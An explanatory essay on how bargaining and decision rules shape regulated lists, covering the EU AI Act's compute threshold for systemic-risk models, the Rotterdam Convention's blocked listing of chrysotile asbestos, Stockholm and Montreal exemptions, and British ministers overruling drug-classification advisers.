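# How political bargaining shapes which AI capabilities are listed as dangerous

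## How regulated lists work, and where AI capabilities appear on them

A regulated list is a legal list whose entries trigger duties, restrictions or bans. Governments keep such lists for narcotic drugs, pesticides, industrial chemicals, air pollutants and goods that need an export licence. A threshold does the same with a number, and anything above it counts as listed. The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, applied both methods to artificial intelligence. A company whose model took more than a set amount of computation to train must test it for large-scale dangers, among other duties, and the European Commission (the EU's executive) must publish a list of such models. An entry on any of these lists may rest on evidence of harm, on a deal among the people with a vote, or, often, on some of both, and telling which requires some knowledge of how the list is made.

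### Why laws use lists

The alternative to a list is a general duty not to cause harm, with officials proving harm case by case. The United States took a similar approach to toxic air pollution before 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to establish that a pollutant was dangerous and then complete a long rulemaking before it could control it. The EPA completed this process for only seven pollutants in about 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*. Meanwhile, polluters were releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic substances a year, according to the EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

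In 1990 Congress reversed the procedure by writing 189 pollutants into the Clean Air Act itself. This made regulation faster, since nobody had to prove acetaldehyde dangerous before limiting it. It also made the rules more certain, because a plant manager can look up a pollutant by name. Enforcement became easier too, because an inspector has to show what came out of the chimney without proving that it made anyone ill.

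The drawback is that lists go out of date. The EPA's *Initial List of Hazardous Air Pollutants with Modifications* gives the current total as 188, which has barely changed in three decades. E&E News reported that several substances came off the list before any were added. The first addition came in 2022, according to Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Adds 1-Bromopropane*. That chemical is a solvent that dry cleaners and metal cleaners use. The law gave the EPA 18 months to answer a complete petition, but when the agency granted the petition to add this one, its head, Andrew Wheeler, said the request had arrived nearly a decade earlier.

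### The path of a list entry

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty against chemicals that persist for years and travel long distances, has one of the more formal processes for adding items to a list. Its *Overview and Mandate* describes the steps. Any member country may nominate a chemical, and a scientific advisory committee checks the nomination against the listing criteria. If the chemical passes, the committee gathers information from governments and observers and writes a risk profile, which it uses to judge whether the chemical's long-distance spread is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action. The committee weighs social and economic considerations only if it finds that global action is warranted. It then makes a recommendation, and a conference of all the member countries decides whether to list the chemical.

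The treaty therefore explicitly allows for economic considerations after the question of harm and before the final decision, so a conference that weighs costs is following the treaty.

A recommendation to list an item can include exemptions, which are uses that stay allowed after listing. IISD's *Committee Advances POPs Review Towards Elimination* describes a meeting where the committee backed listing the flame retardant Dechlorane Plus and the plastics additive UV-328. The committee found that some uses of both chemicals, including in spare parts for vehicles, would have to continue because they lacked safe alternatives. An entry can also stall long before the conference considers it. At the same meeting, the committee put off a decision on a third chemical, the pesticide chlorpyrifos, because members disagreed over the draft risk profile.

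Laws differ widely in how they handle review and removal after listing. The EPA has to make a new rule to remove a pollutant. Other laws let a company request a new review after a set period.

### Hazard, risk and proxy

Nearly every dispute over a list involves the terms hazard, risk and proxy, which drink-driving can illustrate. Hazard is the capacity to cause harm. Alcohol can slow reactions, so it is a hazard even in an unopened bottle. Risk also counts how likely and how large the harm is in actual use, so it depends on who drinks, how much, and whether they then drive. Legislators want to prevent impaired driving, but police can't measure impairment very well at the roadside. Legislators therefore choose a proxy, an easily measured substitute, which in this case is the alcohol in the driver's blood or breath. A limit on that proxy catches some drivers who would have got home safely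 and misses some who are dangerous because they haven't slept.

Lists can be based mainly on hazard or mainly on risk, and EU chemicals law uses both approaches. In a review of that law, the European Commission distinguished automatic measures from case-by-case ones. The cosmetics rules, for example, automatically ban any substance that regulators have classed as causing cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, with narrow exceptions. Legislators considered exposure in general when they wrote the rule, so no one has to estimate how much of the substance a particular face cream would deliver before the ban applies. Under the case-by-case approach, assessors examine each substance in each use. According to the Commission, EU law tends to reserve automatic measures for severe effects, for exposure that is widespread or hard to control, for vulnerable groups such as children, and for substances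 with no identifiable safe dose.

Campaigners and industry also disagree about which approach a law should take. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026) favours automatic triggers, arguing that specific assessments need a huge amount of data that authorities rarely have. Cefic's *Action 2 Increase predictability for regulatory risk management* (2025) presents the chemical industry association's case for starting from realistic information on use and exposure. Much of this disagreement is about who should bear the consequences when data are missing, which more toxicology won't settle.

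### General-purpose AI and the EU's line

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Regulators could set a capability threshold for such models, a level of ability (giving real help with a biological weapon, say) at which extra duties begin. But ability is hard to measure and easy to argue about, while a company can count, or at least estimate, the computation used to train a model. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals.

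The EU chose a compute threshold. The law presumes that a model is highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, 2025), an amount of computation that would take a machine doing a trillion operations a second more than 300,000 years. Models above the threshold fall into a tier for systemic risk. The definitions attached to the EU AI Act's *Article 51* describe this as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread widely and do serious damage to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

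The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the clearest account of what the tier entails. It incorporates the amendments of July 2026, which left the 10²⁵ figure unchanged. All providers of general-purpose models must supply some documentation and have a copyright policy. Those in the systemic-risk tier must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

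This process runs in nearly the opposite order to the Stockholm path. A model enters the tier when it crosses a numerical threshold, and any argument about whether it belongs there comes afterwards. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after learning that it will. The provider may then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, which the Commission accepts or rejects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

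According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, which puts the model tier nearer to regulation by hazard than by risk. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, Ebers (2024) counts that as a defect. He points out that the Act's own definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and he criticises the legislators for relying too little on empirical evidence when they drew up their categories. The description seems right, but it may not be a defect, since a model used in thousands of products looks rather like the widespread, hard-to-control exposure for which EU chemicals law already uses automatic triggers.

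### Who can move the line

Legislators can't amend a statute every time chips get faster, so EU laws often let the Commission fill in or alter the technical parts through delegated acts and implementing acts. The choice between the two determines how much say national governments have.

A delegated act amends or supplements a law. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) requires that law to set out the aims, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power, which covers only the law's "non-essential elements". The Commission drafts the act and must consult experts named by each member state, but it doesn't have to follow their view (Del Monte and Mańko, 2021, *Understanding delegated and implementing acts*). The public normally gets four weeks to comment (European Commission, *Implementing acts*). The Commission then adopts the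 act and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the national governments sit.

Parliament or the Council can block the act but can't rewrite it. They usually have two months to object, but the AI Act gives them three, and either can add three more. They can also revoke the Commission's power. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those absent. The Council needs a qualified majority, which is ordinarily 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. When the Council acts without a proposal from the Commission, as it does here, the treaty raises the required share of member states to 72%, or 20 out of 27, which University of Florida teaching slides call a "super" qualified majority.

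Vetoes are therefore rare. In *A dearth of legislative vetoes*, Kaeding and Stack (2016) counted vetoes of delegated acts, and of measures under an older procedure with similar veto rights, over the decade to 2016. Parliament had issued 13, less than 0.8% of its files, and the Council 14, about 0.2% of its files. In a later case, two parliamentary committees backed an objection to a delegated act defining which investments count as green, but the full Parliament fell short of the 353 votes it needed, EU Law Live reported. Kaeding and Stack still expect the veto to work as a threat, because the Commission would rather adjust a draft in private than lose a public vote.

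An implementing act applies a law uniformly and cannot change its text. The Commission also drafts these acts, but it must normally submit the draft to a committee of national representatives before adopting it. The Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts* describes two versions of the procedure. In the advisory procedure, the committee votes by simple majority and the Commission can ignore the result. In the examination procedure, which the AI Act uses for many of its implementing acts, the committee votes by qualified majority. If a qualified majority supports the act, the Commission must adopt it. If a qualified majority opposes it, the Commission cannot adopt it, but can revise the draft or go to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission may adopt the act unless a simple majority of the committee opposes it, the law rules out adoption,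 or the act concerns certain sensitive subjects such as the protection of health or safety.

Governments thus have more say over implementing acts, partly because they vote before adoption and partly because fewer of them are needed to block one. Fourteen countries can halt a draft implementing act in the examination committee, while it takes twenty to block a delegated act in the Council. Parliament cannot block an implementing act at all. EIPA's *Delegated act or implementing act* (2020) explains that governments therefore push for implementing acts and Parliament for delegated ones, and that negotiators trade the choice against other parts of the law. That choice is not negotiable for the 10²⁵ figure, because it is in the text of the AI Act and only a delegated act can amend the text of a law. A government that dislikes a proposed new figure can say so when consulted, but to block it afterwards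 it needs nineteen other governments to object too.

### What there is to bargain over

Negotiators can bargain over which developers or models AI rules cover, which capabilities or risks the rules name, and how high to set the threshold. Legislators writing a drink-driving law face similar choices when they decide whether it covers cyclists, whether it names cannabis as well as alcohol, and where to set the limit. The EU's definition leaves out models still in research or prototyping that have not reached the market. The EU settled which capabilities or risks to name largely in a separate code of practice.

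These terms need to be considered together, because a concession on one can cancel a gain on another. A low threshold with a broad exemption may cover fewer models than a high threshold with no exemption. The number of models covered can also change while the threshold stays the same. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU's unchanged threshold within months.

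### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to a chemical, a drug or an AI model. What did the evidence show, or the advisers say? Who decided, and under what decision rule (consensus, a vote, or a decision by a minister or commission)? Who pressed for which outcome? Does the evidence explain the change that followed?

What expert advisers recommended is often the easiest question to answer, because they publish their advice. For example, *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, presents six expert reports on general-purpose AI, including one on training-compute thresholds. It is harder to tell how much bargaining shaped the result. A result reflects bargaining to the extent that different negotiators or a different voting rule would have produced a different result from the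 same evidence. Possible signs include a number that changes without any new finding, an exemption that fits one objector's product, and a decision that departs from the advice without giving a reason the law recognises. Lobbying alone proves little, since a company may press for what the evidence already supports. There is also often little documentation, and Kaeding and Stack note that talks between the EU institutions often take place behind closed doors and off the record.

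A bargained result can still be sound. Evidence may show that danger rises with dose, or with computation, without showing where a duty should start. Someone has to choose that point by weighing harms against costs that fall on different people. The parties also know things that the advisers don't, such as which spare parts have no substitute yet. A compromise that keeps a reluctant country in a treaty may prevent more harm than a stricter text it refuses to sign. Kaeding and Stack leave open whether informal bargaining in the EU makes the Commission more accountable to elected members or gives interest groups an easier route to concessions.

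## Asbestos and other treaty chemicals: what changes when one country can block a listing

Governments have argued for about 20 years over whether to add chrysotile, or white asbestos, to an international treaty's list of hazardous chemicals. In 2006 they agreed that it met the listing criteria. At every regular meeting since, a handful of countries have objected, which is enough to stop a listing under the treaty's rules. Because members settled the question of evidence so early, at least formally, the case shows unusually clearly how a decision rule alone can affect the outcome.

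### What a listing would do

The list belongs to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals that was adopted in 1998 and now has 167 parties (member countries). Listing puts a chemical under a procedure called prior informed consent, in which each importing country decides whether to accept the chemical and exporting countries must respect the decision. The procedure mainly helps governments that lack the staff to assess chemicals themselves, and it does not ban any chemicals. Renner (2007), in *Policy*, quotes Carl Smith, vice president of a nonprofit foundation, calling it "just an agreement to share information".

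*2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks, explains how a chemical is listed. A country that has banned or severely restricted a chemical notifies the treaty's secretariat. When notifications from two regions meet the criteria, the Chemical Review Committee, a panel of 31 government-designated experts, recommends a listing and drafts guidance for importers. One criterion is that the country acted after a risk evaluation that reflected how people there use the chemical, so the committee checks countries' risk evaluations rather than doing its own. The conference of all the parties then decides by consensus, which means one objection blocks the listing.

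### Chrysotile since 2006

The committee recommended listing chrysotile in February 2005 and approved the guidance a year later, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos*. It used documents that Australia, Chile, Latvia, Switzerland and the European Community had submitted. In October 2006 the conference accepted that the chemical met the criteria for listing, but didn't list it. Nine more meetings, the latest in May 2025, have also ended without a listing.

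The medical evidence against chrysotile is strong. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) links it to cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary, to mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) and to the lung disease asbestosis. The magazine also cites a 2016 estimate that diseases caused by all types of asbestos kill 180,000 people a year. The treaty already lists every other type of asbestos, but chrysotile is the type people still buy. It made up 94% of world asbestos consumption, according to Swissinfo's *Asbestos impasse "tragic for public health"*, and Renner cites a 2005 estimate that the trade was worth $600 million a year.

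In 2006 the objectors cited either scientific uncertainty or chrysotile's usefulness. The Chrysotile Institute, which the Canadian government funded, blamed asbestos-related disease on another form of asbestos and on dangerous past practices, such as blowing asbestos onto walls. It also defended chrysotile cement as a cheap material for water pipes in poor countries. Critics replied that careful handling was unrealistic in many of the places that bought it. By 2017 an industry association was arguing that the body clears chrysotile more easily than other types of asbestos. Arthur Frank, a public health scientist, told Chemistry World that fibres that leave the lungs may remain elsewhere in the body.

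The list of objectors has changed a good deal. The names for 2011 come from a UN spokesman's account of that year's meeting, reported in Insurance Journal (2011), and may omit some objectors. The names for 2023 come from *UN Convention Defiled* by Kazan-Allen, a campaigner against asbestos, and those for 2025 from the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025).

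| Meeting | Countries named as objecting to chrysotile | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine | Renner |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam | Insurance Journal |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe | Chemistry World |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe | Kazan-Allen |
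| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe | Council of the European Union |

Canada, Iran, Peru and Ukraine objected to listing asbestos in 2006 but spoke in favour of it in 2023. More than half of the original objectors had changed sides, yet asbestos stayed unlisted because one objection is enough to block consensus. New parties can also object, as Belarus did at the 2025 meeting. Russia and Kazakhstan have accounted for as much as 70% of world asbestos production.

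In 2025 the six objectors again said that scientific evidence of harm was lacking, which contradicts what the conference accepted in 2006. They also pointed to chrysotile's economic importance, which is real but isn't a listing criterion under the treaty. The conference agreed with its expert committee but still didn't list chrysotile. Blocking the listing didn't require anyone to overrule the experts, as ministers sometimes do with advice on drugs.

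### The 2023 attempt to allow a vote

In 2017 twelve African countries proposed letting a three-quarters majority list a chemical. The proposal was not adopted, so in 2023 Switzerland, Australia and a dozen other sponsors proposed a new annex for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference couldn't agree to list (Allan, Jackson and colleagues, 2023, *Summary of the Meetings of the Conferences of the Parties*). Parties would still seek consensus on each entry, but three-quarters of those voting could add it if consensus failed. The annex would bind only the countries that ratified it. According to the Australian Government's *Rotterdam Convention*, an importing country would have to consent explicitly to each listed chemical.

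The plan relied on an oddity in the treaty, which requires consensus to change the existing list but only a three-quarters majority to change the treaty itself once efforts at consensus have failed. China argued that the proposal in fact changed the existing list, so no vote could take place. Russia and Saudi Arabia said the sponsors had revised the text too much since the deadline for submitting it. On the last day Nigeria called for a vote anyway. Russia twice appealed against the president's decision to hold one. Each appeal required a secret ballot, and the president won both, with 90 and then 95 votes out of 141.

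When the amendment itself came up, only 132 parties voted. It got 92 votes and needed 99. Even if the nine missing voters had all returned and voted yes, the total would have been 101 out of 141, still short of the 106 needed. This doesn't quite fit Kazan-Allen's view that delaying tactics were to blame because many delegates had left before the vote.

The ballot was secret, so nobody can say for certain who defeated the amendment, but the forty votes against it did not all come from governments that opposed listing asbestos. Argentina, Bolivia, Iran and Japan had all spoken in favour of listing chrysotile three days earlier, yet all four asked to postpone the annex. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reported that the United States, which attended as an observer, warned of a "troubling precedent". The Indian Chemical Council also opposed the change, while trade unions, environmental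 groups and the International Labour Organization supported it. Some governments evidently cared more about keeping their veto over future chemicals than about listing this one. Adopting the amendment might still have achieved little for chrysotile, since the main exporters could have declined to ratify the annex.

### Two listings and eight failures in May 2025

In May 2025, the conference considered ten recommended entries. It adopted two, the pesticide carbosulfan and certain concentrated formulations of the pesticide fenthion. It did not reach consensus on the other eight: chrysotile, mercury, the pesticides acetochlor, chlorpyrifos, iprodione, methyl bromide and paraquat, and a separate entry for concentrated paraquat formulations.

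Carbosulfan and fenthion each had only two objectors in 2023, fewer than any other blocked chemical, and none in 2025. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains that countries that used the two pesticides had been blocking them, whereas producers are behind nearly all the remaining objections. The claim about producers fits chrysotile better than it fits the farm chemicals. Ecuador, Guatemala and Paraguay were among the countries that spoke against listing paraquat, and they argued as users.

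The dispute over iprodione, which farmers use against fungal diseases, is typical. Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025), in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*, report that Argentina, Chile, Iran and Uruguay opposed listing it because they saw no affordable and effective alternative. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala and Iran disputed whether it met the criteria. One delegate, according to the Rotterdam Convention's draft report of the meeting (2025), said iprodione was the only approved product in his country for several major plant diseases, and another feared for small producers of bananas, cocoa, rice and tomatoes.

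Delegates raised similar worries about the weedkillers acetochlor and paraquat. Kenya, Malawi and Iran said they couldn't support listing acetochlor until they had a workable substitute. The arguments over mercury and methyl bromide were partly about duplication, because other treaties already control both. The Council of the European Union replied that costs, substitutes and the behaviour of private buyers lie outside the treaty's criteria. That is correct, but a country can still object for any reason.

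### The objectors' best case

Listing can have consequences that the treaty doesn't mention. In its code of conduct, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats any pesticide on the Rotterdam list as highly hazardous. A separate global framework aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035, so a listing that bans nothing could contribute to a later ban. Argentina also complains that farmers who use a listed pesticide can't certify their crops and lose access to markets, because private certification schemes treat the list as a blacklist.

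There is little evidence for these effects. The EU cited a study of four pesticides that found that listing had little or no effect on price or availability. Campaigners said the main certification schemes had already classed the disputed pesticides as hazardous without a treaty listing. But four pesticides is a small sample, and no study of past prices can show what effect the 2035 target will have.

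The objectors also have a fair complaint about the evidence behind some recommendations. In September 2025 the expert committee reviewed 35 national notifications on 18 pesticides and three proposals to list particularly dangerous formulations. It found that many of the notifications and all three proposals failed the criteria. Many of the national bans hadn't followed a risk evaluation based on local conditions of use, IISD reported. The committee deferred five more notifications because its members couldn't agree whether the underlying evaluations were good enough. Governments with little money and data, which the treaty is supposed to help, often submit thin paperwork, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

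Industry had made this argument for years. CropLife, the pesticide makers' association, said Malaysia's action against paraquat was not based on a risk evaluation and Mozambique's was based only on a first-stage assessment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reports that Gremiagro, an observer from Guatemala, said in 2023 that Mozambique's case against the pesticide terbufos relied on a generic survey of pesticide use. The conference listed terbufos despite this objection.

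The committee's finding gives the objectors only limited support. It shows that many national bans rest on weak assessments, but also that the committee rejects weak cases. It doesn't support objections to listing chrysotile, acetochlor or the concentrated paraquat formulations, because the conference agreed in 2006, 2019 and 2013 respectively that they met the criteria. The objection is stronger for iprodione and the newer recommendations, where parties still dispute whether the criteria are met.

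Each side has also proposed a way to end the deadlock that would favour its own position. Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item that the conference failed to settle in three meetings, though a country could bring it back with updated data. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colombia, the EU and others suggested holding a vote after three failed attempts to agree. Kazakhstan withdrew its proposal. Brazil wanted a permanent committee to examine the treaty's effectiveness, including the work of the expert committee, but most parties rejected the idea. They agreed instead on more training for the experts. The conference will consider the blocked chemicals again in 2027.

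### Bargaining over exemptions under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention, the treaty on long-lived pollutants, holds its conference alongside Rotterdam's, and many of the same countries belong to both. Its members also try for consensus, but if that fails, they can decide by a three-quarters vote. In 2015, they used such a vote to list the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objection. No single country can block a listing, so opponents have more reason to negotiate the details.

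In 2025 the conference listed all three chemicals that its scientific committee had recommended, and delegates bargained over exemptions beyond those the committee had proposed. For the insecticide chlorpyrifos, they refused a general exemption for farming and began limiting the permitted uses to particular pests on particular crops. After further requests, the final text also allows chlorpyrifos against locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and the borers and termites that attack building foundations.

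Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals found in PVC plastic and metalworking fluids, were even harder to negotiate. Delegates reopened the definition of the group, which the committee thought it had settled, after many of the countries' specialists had gone home. The exemptions they agreed on include some PVC building materials, sealants, leather treatment and paint for marking ammunition, and several can run until 2041. The EU asked everyone to stop adding exemptions this way, although an observer recalled that the EU had itself requested some for defence uses.

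The committee hadn't considered many of the added requests necessary. Countries replied that they had no alternative proven to work in their own conditions. Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at an environmental group, disagreed. She told Krishnamurthy in *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* that alternatives exist and that claims to the contrary often hide economic interests. Either side could be right about a given crop or product. The requests arrived during the negotiations, so the committee could not check them first.

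The conference went further with the plastics additive UV-328, which it had listed in 2023. The airline industry had wrongly assured the scientific committee that it was already switching to alternatives. UV-328 turned up in tapes and adhesives on nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for more than 60 countries. In 2025 Ethiopia asked the conference to reopen the entry, something the conference had never done for any chemical, and the parties agreed to an exemption for aircraft until the end of 2030.

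This change was based on new information, though about use rather than toxicity. The quantities were also tiny, at 8 or 9 grams per aircraft and about 36 kilograms for the whole fleet. Delegates were concerned because the conference acted without consulting its scientific committee, and because other industries might learn to keep quiet during the review and ask for an exemption afterwards. The decision strongly urges parties not to do this again. Carlini suspected that airlines were behind the request, but the EU said it needed the exemption too.

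### Voting under the Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Once the treaty controls a substance, member countries can tighten the limits through an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of the countries voting can adopt it, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment then binds all member countries, including those that voted against it, without a new round of ratification, much as a delegated act can change a number in an EU law. Adding a new substance is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

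In practice the parties have agreed their adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote still matters because a country that holds out alone knows it may be outvoted. Expert panels report to the parties at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. The panel on substitutes includes people from the industries concerned, who can often say whether a replacement works.

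Methyl bromide shows the limits of this arrangement. Farmers used the gas to sterilise soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop by 2005, except for "critical uses" where losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and no technically and economically feasible alternative existed. Growers could therefore argue for an exemption on economic grounds. The United States asked for so much that the parties had to call a special meeting in 2004. It received exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, which was more than the 30% it had been allowed the year before the ban. Some of that was to come from existing stocks, and American requests shrank over the following decade.

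The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of methyl bromide exempts quarantine and pre-shipment use, which is the fumigation of traded goods against pests. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in 2025 some delegates cited this exemption as a reason to keep methyl bromide off the Rotterdam list, fearing that a listing would interfere with the permitted use.

### How much the decision rule explains

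Chlorpyrifos offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. On 4 May 2025, governments agreed under the Stockholm Convention to eliminate it, with exemptions. On 8 May, at the same joint session in Geneva, they failed to agree under the Rotterdam Convention that exporters should ask importing countries before shipping it. The science can't have changed in four days, and the formal burden of the two measures doesn't explain the result either, because eliminating a pesticide is much more demanding than exchanging paperwork about it.

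Besides the right to vote, the two treaties differed in what they could offer a country that objected. Under the Stockholm Convention, a country that wanted chlorpyrifos for locusts could get an exemption and drop its objection. Some governments have also opted out of individual Stockholm listings, as several did with UV-328. The Rotterdam Convention has nothing similar to trade. A listing there forbids no use, so there is nothing to exempt, and the treaty has no fund to help farmers switch. A country with a Stockholm exemption might have had an extra reason to resist the Rotterdam listing, if it feared that listing would raise the price of a pesticide it could still legally buy.

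The Rotterdam list has grown despite the consensus rule, from 39 chemicals in 2006 to 56. It includes the types of asbestos that hardly anyone still sells, but not chrysotile, which exporters defend. Industry resistance also mattered under the Montreal Protocol, even though its members could vote and had good technical advice on every substance. They made much bigger concessions on methyl bromide, where growers said the substitutes were too expensive or didn't work, than on most of the refrigerants and aerosol gases for which industry had found replacements. The Protocol also had a fund that paid developing countries to switch, so voting can't explain all of its success.

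Cost and substitutes seem to explain which chemicals attract objectors. The decision rule determines how many objectors it takes to block a listing, and for chrysotile the rule is very probably decisive. If 132 countries voted, as in 2023, 34 would have to vote against a listing to defeat it under a three-quarters rule, and only six spoke against chrysotile that year. The rule's effect on methyl bromide is less certain, because many parties opposed listing it when the 2025 debate opened. Voting to list chrysotile might also change less than campaigners hope, since any country that wanted to keep importing it could consent to the imports.

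## Drug classification: what happens when governments overrule their scientific advisers

Under the Rotterdam Convention, one country can block a listing that the experts recommend. British ministers, by contrast, must consult a scientific advisory body before they change the list of illegal drugs, but they can then do the opposite of what it recommends. They did so for cannabis in 2008, khat in 2013 and nitrous oxide in 2023, each time choosing tighter control than their advisers wanted. They also published their reasons, so readers can check how much the evidence influenced each decision.

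### The three classes and the duty to consult

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into three classes by harmfulness, and the class sets the maximum penalties. *Cannabis* (2008), a report by the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), lists the maximums at the time. Possession carried up to seven years in prison for a Class A drug such as heroin, five for a Class B drug such as amphetamine, and two for a Class C drug such as a benzodiazepine tranquilliser. Supply carried up to life for Class A and 14 years for Class B or C. Moving a drug from C to B therefore raised the maximum for possession but not for supply.

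The Home Secretary, Britain's interior minister, must consult the council before asking Parliament to change the list. The council's members have included psychiatrists, a police commander and the heads of drug charities. The Act doesn't require the minister to follow their advice, but both Houses of Parliament must approve any change.

The ACMD is also restricted to considering a drug's harm to individuals and to society. It pointed out in 2008 that it has no legal basis for weighing the message a classification sends to the public or its effect on police priorities.

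### Cannabis goes back to Class B

Ministers followed the council's advice when they moved cannabis from Class B to Class C in January 2004 and when they kept it there after a review in 2005. In July 2007 they asked for the council's advice a third time because the public was concerned about skunk, a strong form of the drug.

The council agreed that strong cannabis now dominated the market. It found a probable but weak causal link between cannabis and psychotic illness, although psychosis had not become more common in the general population. It cited an estimate that preventing one case of schizophrenia would mean keeping about 5,000 young men, or 20,000 young women, off cannabis. Most members thought the harms were closer to those of other Class C drugs. A minority favoured Class B because strong cannabis was now so widely available.

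In May 2008 the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, accepted all the council's recommendations except the one on class. According to Hansard's *Cannabis* (2008), the official record of the debate, she told MPs that skunk made up 80% of the cannabis police seized on the street, up from 30% in 2002. Its long-term effects were uncertain, so she preferred to "err on the side of caution". She had also considered public perception and police priorities, which she noted were outside the council's remit.

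Smith cited a survey in which 58% of the public wanted cannabis moved up from Class C. The survey, which the council had commissioned, also asked about penalties. Only 24% wanted a maximum sentence above two years for possession, which was the only legal change the move would make. The public seems to have wanted a higher classification without the longer maximum sentence.

The government seems to have made up its mind early. In April, before Smith announced her decision, the MP Evan Harris asked why she was consulting the council if she planned to reject its advice. According to Hansard, she replied that she had only promised to wait for the advice, and that advisers advise while elected governments decide. In May the opposition's David Davis, who supported the change, complained that the Prime Minister had announced his intentions a year earlier and then wasted the year on an advisory body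 he ignored. Chris Huhne, who opposed the change, suggested replacing the council with a committee of tabloid editors.

Both main parties instructed their MPs to support the order, and the Commons approved it by 430 votes to 54, according to The Christian Institute's *Restoring cannabis to Class B vote*. The order took effect on 26 January 2009. New Law Journal's *Cannabis crackdown* (2008) reported that no government had overruled the council for 30 years.

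Reclassifying cannabis had no obvious effect on use. Among people aged 16 to 24, the share who had used it in the past year fell from 25.3% in 2003/04 to 20.9% in 2006/07, mostly while it was in Class C. The share kept falling while cannabis was in Class B, to 16.4% in the year to March 2015 and 12.5% in the year to March 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Drug misuse in England and Wales* (2025). Smith also wanted the police to give more attention to cannabis farms, and a survey of drug use can't measure whether that happened.

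### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, became the council's chair after the cannabis report. In February 2009 the council advised moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, and Smith refused. In a lecture at King's College London that July, Nutt criticised the cannabis decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. After the lecture appeared in print in October, Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him. Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other members resigned within two weeks.

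Johnson had a point, because ministers may confide less in an adviser who publicly attacks their decisions. But Nutt was an unpaid adviser giving an academic lecture on his own subject. A council that can't make ministers follow its advice has influence mainly by explaining the evidence publicly, and Johnson's rule would have prevented much of that.

In March 2010 the government issued its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, which protect advisers' freedom to publish and discuss their research. Under them, ministers should normally meet a committee's chair before rejecting its advice, and should explain publicly why they departed from it. In 2011 the Home Office and the council agreed a working protocol, but Parliament also dropped the requirement that the council include members from particular professions, such as medicine and chemistry. The new rules made it harder to punish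 advisers for speaking, but ministers could overrule the council as freely as before.

### Scoring drugs by harm

Nutt's claims about alcohol and ecstasy drew on a 2007 paper in *The Lancet*, in which he, King, Saulsbury and Blakemore reported how two groups of experts, one of them made up of addiction psychiatrists, had scored 20 substances. The experts rated each substance from 0 to 3 on nine criteria covering physical harm, dependence and social harm, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Heroin and cocaine ranked highest. Alcohol was fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis eleventh, ecstasy eighteenth and khat last. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between a substance's score and its legal class.

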